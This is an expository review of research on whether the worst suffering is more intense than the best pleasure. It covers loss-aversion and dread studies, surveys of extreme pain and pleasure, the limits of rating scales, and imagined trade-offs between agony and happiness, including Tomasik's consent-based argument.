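Dawson and Johnson looked for loss aversion in everyday life. They analysed 125,026 responses from 13,969 people in the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same people every year. Each year, people said whether they were financially better off, worse off or about the same as the year before. They also answered questions about psychological distress, such as losing sleep over worry, and Dawson and Johnson turned the answers into a measure of well-being from 0 to 36.

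They then compared how each person felt in different years. Compared with years when their finances had stayed the same, people's well-being was 1.06 points lower when they said they were worse off and 0.52 points higher when they said they were better off. The effect of a loss was 2.05 times that of a gain, which is close to the usual estimates of lambda.

This is better evidence about feelings than choices about coin tosses, but the survey didn't ask how much better or worse off people were. If a typical loss was 20 per cent of someone's income and a typical gain was 10 per cent, people who felt equal gains and losses equally strongly would produce the same result. Dawson and Johnson adjusted for people's social and economic circumstances, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Distress can also make people view their finances more gloomily. And a questionnaire about distress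 may be better at detecting when someone becomes miserable than when a contented person becomes delighted.

Expectations also seem to matter. *The asymmetric effect of expectations on subjective well-being* (2015) used twelve years of data from the same survey and found that people's well-being fell substantially when their finances turned out worse than they had expected. This supports Katja Grace's suggestion that minds judge good and bad relative to what they expect. But because both studies used the same survey, they share many of its weaknesses, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

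### Dread and savouring

The survey also asked people how they expected their finances to change over the next year. Dawson and Johnson used the answers to compare dread, the displeasure of expecting something bad, with savouring, the pleasure of expecting something good. People's well-being was 0.58 points lower when they expected to be worse off and 0.09 points higher when they expected to be better off, so dread had about six times the effect of savouring.

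The ratio of 6.19 is uncertain because the effect of savouring was small. Dawson and Johnson give a 95 per cent interval of 0.026 to 0.163 points for it. Dread would be 3.6 times as strong as savouring if the true effect of savouring were at the top of that interval, and 22 times as strong if it were at the bottom.

Dawson and Johnson think the sixfold difference has two sources. Losses feel about twice as bad as gains feel good, so there is about twice as much to dread as to savour. They attribute the remaining factor of three to dread being a stronger emotion than savouring, which they call dread aversion. Their figures suggest that this factor could also be described as anticipation being weaker than the event, especially for gains. Expecting a loss had 55 per cent of the effect of having one, while expecting a gain had only 18 per cent.

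One reason may be that waiting is unpleasant whatever people are waiting for. According to *Impatience and savoring vs dread* (2020), people enjoy imagining a good event but dislike waiting for it, while they dislike both imagining a bad event and waiting for it. Suppose that imagining a holiday feels like +5, imagining an operation feels like −5, and waiting for either feels like −3. Looking forward to the holiday then feels like +2, and dreading the operation feels like −8.

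People sometimes put off a pleasure to savour it. *Looking at Spillovers in the Mirror* describes a study in which the economist George Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay for a kiss from the film star of their choice, or to avoid a 110-volt electric shock. They would pay more for a kiss in three days than for an immediate one. They would also pay more to avoid a shock in a year than one in three days, presumably because they would dread it for the whole year.

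Dread can make people avoid a risk even if losses feel no worse than gains. In one of Dawson and Johnson's examples, a person faces an even chance of winning or losing $100 and must wait three periods for the result. Winning feels exactly as good as losing feels bad. In each period, savouring the possible win adds pleasure worth 5 per cent of the win, while dreading the possible loss adds displeasure worth 10 per cent of the loss. After allowing for the even odds, the wait adds 7.5 units of pleasure and 15 units of displeasure, so the person would pay $7.50 to avoid the gamble. A researcher who knew only about the choice might conclude that losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good.

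In the survey, people with a larger gap between dread and savouring said they were less willing to take risks. Those whose gap was far above average rated their willingness at 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5.6 for those whose gap was far below average. The relationship was much weaker after Dawson and Johnson accounted for personality, mainly because anxious and emotionally unstable people tended to have a larger gap and to be less willing to take risks.

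Dread could also explain why people refuse to accept five minutes of agony in return for five minutes of bliss. Someone who had to wait a week for both might suffer far more from the dread than from the agony itself. That dread would be real suffering and a good reason to refuse, but it would make the bad part of the trade longer without making its worst moment more intense. Starting the agony immediately would remove most of the dread and better show how the person weighs the two experiences themselves.

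### From small losses to the worst outcomes

Suppose researchers proved that lambda is exactly 2 for everyone, and that it describes how people feel as well as how they choose. The worst possible feeling could still be either weaker or far stronger than the best. To see why, let the feelings caused by a gain or loss of size x be

gain: 10 × (1 − e^(−x/10))

loss: −M × (1 − e^(−2x/M)).

Both feelings grow with x but level off. As x becomes very large, the exponential terms shrink to zero, so the best possible feeling is +10 and the worst is −M. When y is very small, 1 − e^(−y) is almost equal to y, so a tiny gain feels like +x and a tiny loss like −2x. Lambda near zero is therefore 2, whatever the value of M.

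The table shows three minds that differ only in M.

| Size of gain or loss (x) | Gain | Loss if M = 5 | Loss if M = 20 | Loss if M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | +0.95 | −1.65 | −1.90 | −2.00 |
| 10 | +6.32 | −4.91 | −12.64 | −19.80 |
| 100 | +10.00 | −5.00 | −20.00 | −181.27 |
| No limit | +10 | −5 | −20 | −1,000 |

An experimenter who used gains and losses of 0.1 would find almost the same lambda for all three minds, between 1.97 and 2.01. But the first mind's worst feeling is half as intense as its best, while the third mind's worst feeling is a hundred times as intense as its best. Only the second mind feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain at every size. If people expect the worst suffering to be twice as intense as the best pleasure because lambda is 2, they are assuming that human minds are like the second one.

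Telling these minds apart would take very large stakes. At x = 1, the losses of the second and third minds differ by only 5 per cent, far less than the spread in existing estimates of lambda. The difference becomes obvious around x = 10, but by then the second mind has reached more than half of its worst possible feeling, and no ethical experiment could cause losses that bad.

The prospect theory formula doesn't solve this problem, because it has no highest or lowest value. With equal exponents, a loss counts lambda times as much as an equal gain at every size. This constant ratio follows from the choice of formula, and Tversky and Kahneman fitted theirs to amounts of about $400 or less. With unequal exponents, the ratio changes with the amount. Suppose a loss of one dollar counts twice as much as a gain of one dollar. If the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a loss of a million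 dollars counts about eight times as much as an equal gain. If the exponents are swapped, it counts only about half as much.

The evidence is mixed on how loss aversion changes with the stakes. Zeif and Yechiam's results suggest that the gap between losses and gains grows with the amount, while Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's suggest that it stays about the same or shrinks slightly. Even a clear trend would be hard to extend from money to agony, because a person who has lost everything they own has no more money to lose but could still suffer severe pain, such as from a kidney stone.

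## Surveys of the most intense pains and pleasures people have had

Researchers can study the extremes more directly by asking people about the worst and best experiences they have had. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) did this in a pilot survey of 97 adults, reported in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. They mainly wanted to know how wide the range of human feeling is, but their data also bear on whether pain can be more intense than pleasure.

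### The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the most intense pains and pleasures are each at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. It is named after heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call the rival view "constrained valence". It holds that the most intense feelings are at most ten times as intense as the mildest, or that anything stronger is too rare to matter in practice, so a fiftyfold range would fit neither definition.

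Either view could be true with or without peak asymmetry, but the range of intensities limits how large an asymmetry could be. Suppose the mildest pain and pleasure both have an intensity of 1. If no feeling can exceed 10, the worst pain is at most ten times as intense as the best pleasure. If feelings can reach 1,000, the worst pain could be hundreds of times as intense as the best pleasure, or the reverse.

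Gómez-Emilsson (2019) argued for a wide range of intensity in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, a report for the Qualia Research Institute, a San Francisco group that studies consciousness. He suggests reading pain and pleasure scales as logarithmic, so that each extra point multiplies the intensity. One example is Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insect sting him and rated the pain from 1 to 4. Schmidt said each number was like ten of the one before, which would make a 4 a thousand times as painful as a 1. Another is the KIP scale for cluster headache, on which a 10 is supposed to be ten times as intense as a 5. If every point on that scale multiplies pain by the same amount, a 10 is about 63 times as intense as a 1. These multipliers are the impressions of a few people, and Gómez-Emilsson offers no similar scale for pleasure.

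He also suggests, unusually, that the Weber–Fechner law may hold because each noticeable step is a percentage increase in the feeling itself, not because the senses compress strong signals. If each step adds 10 per cent, 25 steps multiply a feeling by about 11 and 50 steps by about 117. A mind with 50 steps of pain and 25 of pleasure would then have a worst pain about 11 times as intense as its best pleasure, rather than twice.

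### Whether pains and pleasures differed

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ran their survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They paid $1.75 for each of 110 responses and discarded 13 that seemed to come from bots or from people who weren't answering seriously. Ninety of the 110 places required "Masters" status, which, as Gómez-Emilsson explained in 2019, means that a worker has a good record on the site. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "master's qualification" and describe the respondents as highly educated because of it, although the status isn't based on education.

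Each person named their three most painful and three most pleasurable experiences and wrote a short account of the most painful and the most pleasurable. They rated the experiences on a slider from 0 (no pain or pleasure) to 10 (the highest possible). They then estimated how many times worse their most painful experience was than their second most painful, and answered a similar question about pleasure.

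| | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio of most to second most intense | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Middle half of the ratios | 1.5 to 5.0 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| Mean ratio | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Mean score of the most intense experience | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Mean score of the second most intense | 7.7 | 8.4 |

The ratios come from 77 people for each kind of experience, and the scores from 65 for pain and 64 for pleasure, after Gómez-Emilsson and Percy removed ambiguous or contradictory answers. The results for pain and pleasure look very similar. The mean ratio is higher for pleasure only because one person answered 99, and without that answer it would be about 4.8. There is weak evidence of a longer tail for pain, since a quarter of people rated their worst pain at least five times as intense as their second worst. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also excluded six ratios of 100 or more, five of which were about pain.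 But if such answers were equally likely for pain and pleasure, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five.

Even a clear difference in these ratios would not show whether peak asymmetry holds, because each ratio compares a pain with a pain or a pleasure with a pleasure. Vera's kidney stone was −90 and her other bad episodes were −10, so she would answer 9 for pain. Her sister's wedding was +30 and her other good experiences were +10, so she would answer 3 for pleasure. Someone whose two worst pains were −9 and −1 and whose two best pleasures were +90 and +30 would give the same answers, although their best pleasure was ten times as intense as their worst pain. The slider scores don't show how pains compare with pleasures either, because each slider ended at the most intense possible feeling of its own kind.

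In one question, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy did ask people whether their most extreme pleasure or their most extreme pain had been more intense. The paper gives no results for this question, although the data are in a public repository. They write that a larger sample would let them investigate asymmetries between pleasure and pain.

### Whether the answers imply a wide range

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy list five ways to test their hypothesis. Three are to compare people's most intense experiences with their mildest, their average or their second most intense ones. The other two are to examine how intensities are distributed and to ask people directly about the extremes they can imagine. The pilot compared the most intense experiences with the second most intense and examined the distribution. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy thought people would remember specific peaks better than mild or average moments.

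They reason that if the top experience is twice as intense as the next, about six such steps would cover a hundredfold range (six doublings make 64 and seven make 128). But the other steps may be smaller. Someone whose worst pain was a 10 and whose other pains ranged from 1 to 5 would also report a ratio of 2, but their whole range would be only tenfold.

For the second test, they simulated people who each remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The intensities followed a bell curve in one version and a lognormal distribution in the other. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of intensity follows a bell curve, and very large values are much more common. They calculated the ratio between the intensities of each person's top two experiences and compared the results with the 77 answers about pleasure. The lognormal version fitted the answers better at almost every point.

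Before making this comparison, however, they rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large the ratios are. With their settings, the most intense of a simulated person's 1,000 lognormal memories would typically be only about 1.2 times as intense as the second. Gómez-Emilsson got larger ratios in 2019 by drawing 17,000 days of pain from a much wider distribution. But that distribution implies about one day in six is at least 148 times as painful as the median day, which is hard to believe.

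The ratios may also reflect how people use numbers more than how they feel. People who say "ten times worse" may just mean "much worse", and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that future surveys test whether respondents tend to exaggerate. About one in six of the 77 people rated their second most intense experience above their most intense one, so the task clearly confused some of them.

### How a 0-to-10 scale could compress the top

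The pilot is more convincing as evidence that scores near 10 understate differences in intensity. The median scores for people's worst and second worst pains were 9.6 and 8.0. If the scale were proportional, the worst pain would be 1.2 times as intense as the second worst, but the median person said it was twice as intense. For pain, 86 per cent of people stated a larger ratio than their scores implied, and for pleasure 88 per cent did.

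Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the scale has a "kink". People may use it proportionally up to about 8 or 9 and then squeeze everything stronger into the space that remains. Suppose a man has called a sprained ankle a 5 and a broken leg an 8. If he later has a kidney stone that hurts five times as much as the broken leg, he can't call it a 40, so he calls it a 10. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think there may be at least another tenfold increase in intensity between 9 and 10.

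This matters for peak asymmetry because the compression could be stronger on one side. If the strongest pains are ten times as intense as a 9 and the strongest pleasures are only slightly more intense than a 9, people will still give both a 10. The pilot neither shows nor rules out such a difference.

### Objections to the hypothesis

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer six objections themselves:

1. Nerve cells need time to recover after firing, which limits how strongly a brain can respond. They reply that this doesn't tell us where the limit is.
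2. The senses become less sensitive as signals get stronger. They reply that someone overwhelmed by pain may fail to notice an increase that still makes the experience worse.
3. People adapt to good and bad events. They reply that adaptation happens over time and doesn't prevent an intense feeling at first.
4. Each extra unit of something good usually adds less satisfaction. They reply that the resulting limit may still be far above everyday feelings.
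5. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) found that the chance of people changing something in their lives, such as a job, rises in a roughly straight line with their reported dissatisfaction. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy doubt that satisfaction with a job has the same range as pain and pleasure.
6. Feelings use energy, so evolution should make them only as strong as necessary. They reply that several causes of pain or pleasure can occur together, and that a brain able to register them all needs a much wider range than it normally uses.

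Most of these replies show only that a wide range is possible. The sixth gives a reason to expect such a range, but it assumes that the brain adds causes together instead of letting the most urgent one take over.

Readers of the 2019 report raised other problems. One pointed out that Schmidt chose to make his scale logarithmic, which does not show that other people use scales that way. The worst pains could be far worse than most people imagine even if everyone used pain scales proportionally. Another reader distinguished the strength of a pain from how bad it feels. Some people enjoy very spicy food, and a few feel pain without minding it, so a tenfold increase in pain might not make it ten times as unpleasant. Gómez-Emilsson replied that above a certain intensity pain overwhelms everything else. He mentioned an experienced meditator who can bear broken bones calmly but still suffers from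 kidney stones.

A third reader doubted that most suffering could come from rare extremes, because animals would then spend most of their effort avoiding extreme pain. Gómez-Emilsson answered that cluster headaches would disrupt behaviour just as much if they were a hundredth as painful. That may be true, but then behaviour cannot confirm the hypothesis at the highest intensities, where it matters most.

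### Cluster headache, childbirth and kidney stones

There is much better survey evidence on severe pain alone. Cluster headache causes attacks of intense pain around one eye. For *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions*, Burish and colleagues (2021) asked 1,604 patients to rate, from 0 to 10, their attacks and any other painful conditions they had experienced. Attacks averaged 9.7, labour pain 7.2, pancreatitis 7.0 and kidney stones 6.9. About 72 per cent of patients gave their attacks a 10.

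These comparisons are unusually useful because people had felt the pains they were comparing. The survey collected 308 ratings of labour pain and 239 of kidney stones, though only 30 of pancreatitis. But everyone in the survey had cluster headache, and someone who has felt a worse pain may give labour a lower score than other mothers would. Cluster headache may even change how other pains feel. Lim (2011), in *Hedonic scaling*, describes experiments in which people judged which of two differences in loudness was larger, without having to give any numbers, and the range of tones they heard affected their judgments. Lim adds that it is unclear whether liking and disliking work the same way.

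Memory may have raised the ratings too. When Snoer and colleagues (2019) had 57 patients record 500 attacks in diaries, the median rating was only about 7. Some of those attacks may have been mild ones that people forget when they describe a typical attack. According to The Hospitalist, the patient group Cluster Busters helped fund the larger survey, and one of the researchers, the psychologist Larry Schor, has the condition. Those ties don't make the ratings wrong. But patients who answer a survey about their illness may be those it affects most.

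Burish and colleagues found that some pains are much worse than others that people already consider terrible, so comparing the best pleasure with childbirth or a kidney stone could understate any asymmetry between the worst pain and the best pleasure. They did not ask about pleasure.

### Reports of extreme pleasure

There is much less evidence on extreme pleasure. The most common peaks in the pilot were ordinary experiences. Gómez-Emilsson counted 42 mentions of falling in love, with a mean rating of 8.7, and 41 of the birth of children, with a mean of 9.2. Sex had 19 mentions and also averaged 8.7. Among pains, the death of a father had 19 mentions and averaged 8.5, while kidney stones had nine and averaged only 6.0.

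Four of the 97 people listed the drug MDMA among their top three experiences. Gómez-Emilsson cites a survey in which about 12 per cent of people had taken it. If the same share of his respondents had, about 12 had tried it and a third of those put it in their top three. This suggests that drugs can compete with the best moments of ordinary life, but it rests on only four people. He also asked people who had taken 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic, how intense it was. They usually said a strong dose was at least 100 times as intense as everyday experience. He doesn't say how many people he asked, and they were describing the intensity of consciousness in general, not of pleasure.

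A small minority of people with temporal lobe epilepsy feel ecstasy during seizures. Dostoevsky, who seems to have been one of them, described a happiness "unthinkable in the normal state". The researcher Picard interviewed patients with similar seizures, including a 64-year-old woman who spoke of an immense joy beyond physical sensation. Some Buddhist meditators describe the jhanas, states of deep concentration in which pleasure can grow until it drives out the pain of sitting still. Gómez-Emilsson presents these as individual accounts, without ratings that could be compared with the 9.7 for cluster headache.

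We can infer little about the feelings themselves from the difference in sample size, because doctors see many people in extreme pain but hardly anyone seeks treatment for extreme joy. One reader of the 2019 report suspected that the worst experiences are more intense than the best, at least leaving out rare states such as the jhanas and those caused by 5-MeO-DMT. But a claim about the best pleasure a mind can have must include states that most people never reach.

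### Scales anchored at the strongest imaginable feeling

Bartoshuk found that the same rating can stand for different intensities, and food scientists have developed scales to deal with this. *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale with the Hedonic 9-Point Scale* (Snyder, Bartoshuk and colleagues, 2014) describes an alternative to the standard nine-point scale in which people rate a food against the strongest liking or disliking they can imagine, not just against other foods.

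The study *Testing Links of Food-Related Olfactory Perception to Peripheral Ghrelin and Leptin Concentrations* used a version of the scale that runs from −100 to +100. On the matching scale for the strength of a sensation, "strong" is at 35 and "very strong" at 53, and the labels for liking have similar spacing. Almost half of each side is therefore available for feelings beyond "very strong", which should leave more room at the top than a 0-to-10 scale does.

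These scales share the flaw of any questionnaire that gives both extremes the same number. Researchers fix the two ends at equal distances from neutral, so people can't say where the ends belong. *The Association between Salt Taste Perception, Mediterranean Diet and Metabolic Syndrome* also uses such a scale, a 100-millimetre line with "greatest imaginable dislike" at one end, "greatest imaginable like" at the other and neutral exactly in the middle.

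Suppose the strongest pain Vera can imagine is −200 and the strongest pleasure is +40. If she rates pains out of 100 against that pain and pleasures out of 100 against that pleasure, her kidney stone scores −45 and her sister's wedding +75, so the wedding looks more extreme even though it was a third as intense. If she rates both against the strongest feeling of any kind, the wedding scores +15 and the ratings show the true ratio. A useful survey would need to ask for the second kind of rating explicitly, or have people match both experiences to something neutral, such as Bartoshuk's tones or the bright light described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash*.

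### How long the extremes last

Pain and pleasure differ more clearly in how long they last. According to *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, a clinical guideline, attacks last from 15 minutes to three hours and can happen up to eight times a day, in bouts lasting from a week to a year. A patient with four one-hour attacks a day for eight weeks would spend 224 hours in pain. Gómez-Emilsson also quotes a man whose chronic pain ranges from 6 to 10 depending on the day. By contrast, Dostoevsky's ecstasy came in the moments before a seizure, and an orgasm lasts seconds. Being in love can last for years, but not at its most intense.

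One possible reason is that people get used to pleasures faster than to pains. The evidence for this is weak. *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* reviews earlier experiments in which people saw the same pictures repeatedly. In one, pleasant pictures lost intensity and unpleasant ones did not, but none of the others found a statistically significant difference. Pain may last longer simply because injuries and illnesses last longer than the things that cause pleasure.

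Burish and colleagues found no link between how painful people's cluster headaches were and how long they lasted. But in the pilot, Gómez-Emilsson didn't tell people whether to choose their worst minute or their worst month, so duration could easily have affected their answers. Bereavement may have scored higher than kidney stones because grief lasts longer and matters more to people, even if no moment of it was as intense.

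### Memory and who takes part

People often remember pain inaccurately. In *Painful Memories*, a study of older patients who had visited an emergency department, only 37 per cent reliably recalled three months later how much pain they had been in, while 44 per cent overestimated it and 19 per cent underestimated it. *Accuracy of retrospective pain measurement in patients with chronic pain* found that people rated their pain over the past week higher than they had in their daily ratings. But Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite evidence that bad memories fade faster than good ones, which could make old pains seem milder. It isn't clear which effect is stronger for experiences from decades ago.

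Surveys also miss many of the worst experiences. People who burned to death cannot respond, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy hope that none of their respondents had been tortured. They therefore expect their survey to understate the full range of both pain and pleasure. It may understate pain more, because people seldom die from extreme pleasure.

Few people have felt anything close to both extremes. The pilot included two mentions of cluster headache, one of opiates and none of the jhanas. Childbirth may be the most common exception, because it can bring one of the worst pains of a woman's life and one of her greatest joys within a few hours. Some people with temporal lobe epilepsy have seizures that bring intense pleasure, intense pain or both. Those who have felt both could compare two extremes caused by the same illness, instead of a pain and a pleasure from unrelated events.

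## What people would accept in exchange for extreme suffering

Few people have experienced both extremes, so most studies that compare them ask about an imagined trade. The answer gives an exchange rate, which is how much pleasure someone would require to accept a given amount of suffering. Suppose Vera would accept another minute of her kidney stone only in return for nine minutes as good as the best part of her sister's wedding. On her scale, the stone was three times as intense as the wedding (−90 against +30), which accounts for a factor of three. The other factor of three comes from her giving each unit of suffering three times the weight of a unit of pleasure. A researcher who knew only her answer could not separate the two factors.

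### Naming a price

Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it, as Caviola, Althaus and colleagues recount in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). When Rozin and Royzman asked how many minutes of pleasure would be enough, the lowest answer was 800. In another version, the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, and all but one participant said no number of people would be enough. But the button hurts one person to benefit others, and many people would refuse to do that whatever they thought about the strength of pain and pleasure.

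Tomasik (2015), in *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare*, avoided this problem by using a scenario in which the same person gets both the pain and the reward. He asked about 100 people to imagine a genie offering them extra years of happy, youthful life if they first burned in petrol flames for one minute. Most people wanted many years in return, and almost half said they would refuse any number.

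A year has 525,600 minutes, so someone who would only just accept a minute of burning in exchange for a year of happy life treats that minute as about half a million times as bad as a minute of happy life is good. Most minutes of a happy year are far less good than the best pleasure. If the best pleasure is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary happy minute, then a minute of burning is about 526 times as bad as a minute of the best pleasure is good.

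Tomasik lists several reasons to distrust the answers. Some people may have suspected a trick, or assumed that their burns would never heal. Others may not have wanted to live longer. One option ranged from 15 years to a trillion trillion trillion years, which may have made huge numbers seem normal.

*Survey Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) asked 1,090 volunteers from social media how likely they would have to be to go to heaven, rather than hell, before they preferred a world with both places to one where death ends in oblivion. If p is the lowest chance a person would accept, that person treats hell as p/(1 − p) times as bad as heaven is good. An answer of 50 per cent means that the two are equal, and 90 per cent means that hell is nine times as bad. Answers spanned the whole range, including 69 people who would have accepted certain damnation and 320 who would accept only certain salvation,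 which no finite ratio can express.

Part of this spread arises because people imagine hell differently. One reader would have taken odds of 60 to 40 for some of the milder versions, but wanted close to 100 per cent for the worst. The survey also asked, for example, whether people would rather die painlessly now or spend the rest of their lives working 16 hours a day as a cashier. People who chose oblivion over suffering on one question were only slightly more likely to do so on another.

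People may not have a single exchange rate between suffering and happiness. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus imagines a woman called Anna who would want many years of flourishing life in return for a minute of torture, but would go through a week of depression for one good hour. He suggests giving people thirty such dilemmas and checking whether those who demand a lot of happiness in return for suffering in some also do so in the rest. He expects answers to change with the wording, such as whether a question is about "creating" or "preserving" a world, and he grants that people may make up their numbers.

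### How many happy people outweigh one unhappy person

Caviola and colleagues asked about whole populations. In their first experiment, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, participants thought it would be better for this world to exist than not if at least about 75 per cent of its people were happy, which is three happy people for each unhappy one.

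Averaging percentages can make strong views look moderate. If one person answers 50 per cent and another answers 99, the average is 74.5 per cent, or about three happy people for each unhappy one, although the second person wants 99.

The second experiment, with 356 people, used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. Each participant considered one combination of mild or extreme happiness with mild or extreme unhappiness. The last column of the table below gives the share of happy people at which happiness and suffering would cancel out if "extreme" means 100 and "mild" means 1.

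| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share required to be happy | Share at which the totals cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with any stable exchange rate. People who weighed extreme happiness against mild unhappiness answered as if suffering counted about 160 times as much as happiness, while those who weighed mild happiness against extreme unhappiness answered as if it counted about a twentieth as much. Participants seem mostly to have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people, and to have adjusted the size of that majority only slightly for intensity.

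The first two rows are relevant to whether bad feelings grow faster than good ones as both become extreme. Participants required a larger majority when both were extreme, as Caviola and colleagues had predicted, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

To separate intensity from moral weight, Caviola and colleagues told another 278 people that the happiness and unhappiness were mild and exactly equal in intensity. Participants also had to accept that the people in this world would find an hour of one plus an hour of the other neither good nor bad overall. They still required 61 per cent happiness on average, or about one and a half times as much happiness as unhappiness. But the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51. In the earlier experiment, only 20 per cent of those who compared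 mild happiness with mild unhappiness gave either answer.

Caviola and colleagues conclude that people may both see suffering as more intense and give it more weight. If the weight of 1.5 also applied to torture and falling in love, the three-to-one rate would imply that people think torture is about twice as intense as falling in love. This estimate is uncertain because nobody has measured how much weight people give to extreme suffering compared with equally intense pleasure.

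The asymmetry disappeared when 157 people judged the effect of adding one person to a world of a million people who all felt neutral. On a seven-point scale, they thought a person at +100 would improve the world by 1.06 points and a person at −100 would make it worse by 0.92. In a pilot, people said how many happy lives a new world would need for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create it. The average answer was roughly 100, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering. Ratios from 1:1 to 100:1 vary too much to support any particular estimate of how the worst suffering compares with the best pleasure, though nearly all of these averages give more weight to suffering.

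### States worse than death

Health economists use the time trade-off method to ask people how many years in full health would be as good as a longer time in worse health. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* cites this method as one source of evidence on how people weigh good and bad parts of a life. Full health scores 1 and death scores 0, so if Vera thinks ten years with a bad back would be as good as seven healthy years, the bad back scores 0.7.

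People consider some states worse than death, so those states need negative scores. In one version of the method, Vera chooses between dying now and living for ten more years, of which the first t are in the bad state and the rest are healthy. If she finds the two options equally good, the score is

−(10 − t) / t.

If t is 2, two bad years cancel out eight healthy ones, and the state scores −4. The score falls as t shrinks, but the shortest period on offer limits how low it can go. If that period is three months, nobody can give a score below −39, even if they would refuse an hour in that state. Since a few scores like this would dominate an average, researchers have often divided by 10 instead of t, which keeps every score above −1. The −4 then becomes −0.8 and the −39 becomes −0.975.

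In a different version, people imagine ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state, and say how many healthy years followed by death would be equally good. Someone who answers four has given up six healthy years to avoid ten bad ones, and scores −0.6. Someone who would rather die at once than live through all twenty years has no more years to give up, and scores −1. She gets that score whether she would have needed 11 or 1,000 healthy years to make up for the bad ones.

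Because the scores cannot go below −1, the worst state of health can never appear worse than full health is good. The scores therefore show that people consider some suffering worse than death, but not how much worse. The top of the scale is full health, which is far below ecstasy. Death, which is scored as 0, also may not match the neutral point. For example, a man in constant pain may want to go on living for his children, and his state would then score above 0 even if he never had a pleasant hour.

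### Before, during and after

People in all these surveys were presumably fairly comfortable when they answered. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a person might judge differently under torture than at home in front of her computer.

Even mild pain can shift such judgements. In experiments described by Medical Xpress (2011), some people kept one arm in ice-cold water while others kept one in room-temperature water. Those in mild pain judged real interrogation techniques more painful and less morally acceptable. Ten minutes after taking their arms out of the ice water, people judged the pain of extreme cold much as the comparison group did. People who are not in pain therefore probably underestimate agony, though the experiments don't show by how much.

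Asking people who have already suffered doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik (2015) says he cannot recreate how awful his worst suffering felt. This is compatible with the finding that emergency patients overestimated their earlier pain more often than they underestimated it, because a patient may remember that her pain was a 9, or even call it a 10, without being able to feel again how bad it was. Some people also don't accept the bargain afterwards. Tomasik mentions Dax Cowart, who suffered so badly that even in retrospect he wished someone had killed him.

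Dread can instead make people overestimate how bad the agony would be, so they might refuse the exchange even when calm. People who accept while calm might change their minds within the first minute of agony.

### Consent in the moment

Tomasik thinks no point of view is impartial between moments of agony and calmer ones. Someone in agony may be willing to give up all future pleasure to make it stop. Her calmer self may have agreed to the agony for a reward, but that self wasn't the one being tortured. Tomasik sides with the person in agony and suggests that later happiness can make up for suffering only if the sufferer would agree, at every moment, to go on for the sake of what comes later. A marathon runner who could stop but keeps running meets this condition, while a torture victim who would give up anything to end the torture doesn't.

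As stated, the rule is too strict. A person who gets nothing in return for a pinprick has no reason to consent to it, so a single pinprick could count against a paradise enjoyed by others. Tomasik considers asking instead whether the person would consent if he himself would experience all the world's pleasures and pains. Most people would then accept the pinprick, but some pains would still be too much.

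Elliot Olds proposed a different change, in which the victim can end the torture by returning to the moment before she agreed to it, with her brain exactly as it was. She gets immediate relief, but she will make the same choice again. If she prefers this to not existing, she still endorses the bargain in a sense. Tomasik expects he would choose not to exist.

Several of Tomasik's readers pointed out that the same argument can be made for pleasure. A woman might calmly decide that a brief ecstasy is not worth years of suffering, but once she feels the ecstasy, she would accept any amount of later suffering to make it continue. If a trade can be rejected because someone in agony would refuse it, one could equally be justified because someone in ecstasy would accept it. Tomasik accepts that this "consent-based positive utilitarianism" is a valid position, but says he rejects it because the negative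 version fits his moral intuitions.

With that concession, the consent argument no longer supports peak asymmetry. A person who would give up anything to escape a pain could do no more to escape one twice as intense, just as the fox already running from the fire as fast as it can could not run faster. The willingness to give up everything shows that a feeling completely controls someone's choices, and extreme pleasure might do the same. Andrew McKnight made the related objection to Tomasik that choices made in the heat of the moment or under addiction are a poor guide to how good or bad experiences are.

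### Intensity and moral weight

Tomasik believes that severe pains tend to be more intense than severe pleasures in evolved animals, but his moral view does not depend on this. He imagines a button that would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and bliss matched in intensity as closely as possible. It feels obvious to him that nobody should press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree. The torture-and-love experiment gives him some support, though it did not match the intensities.

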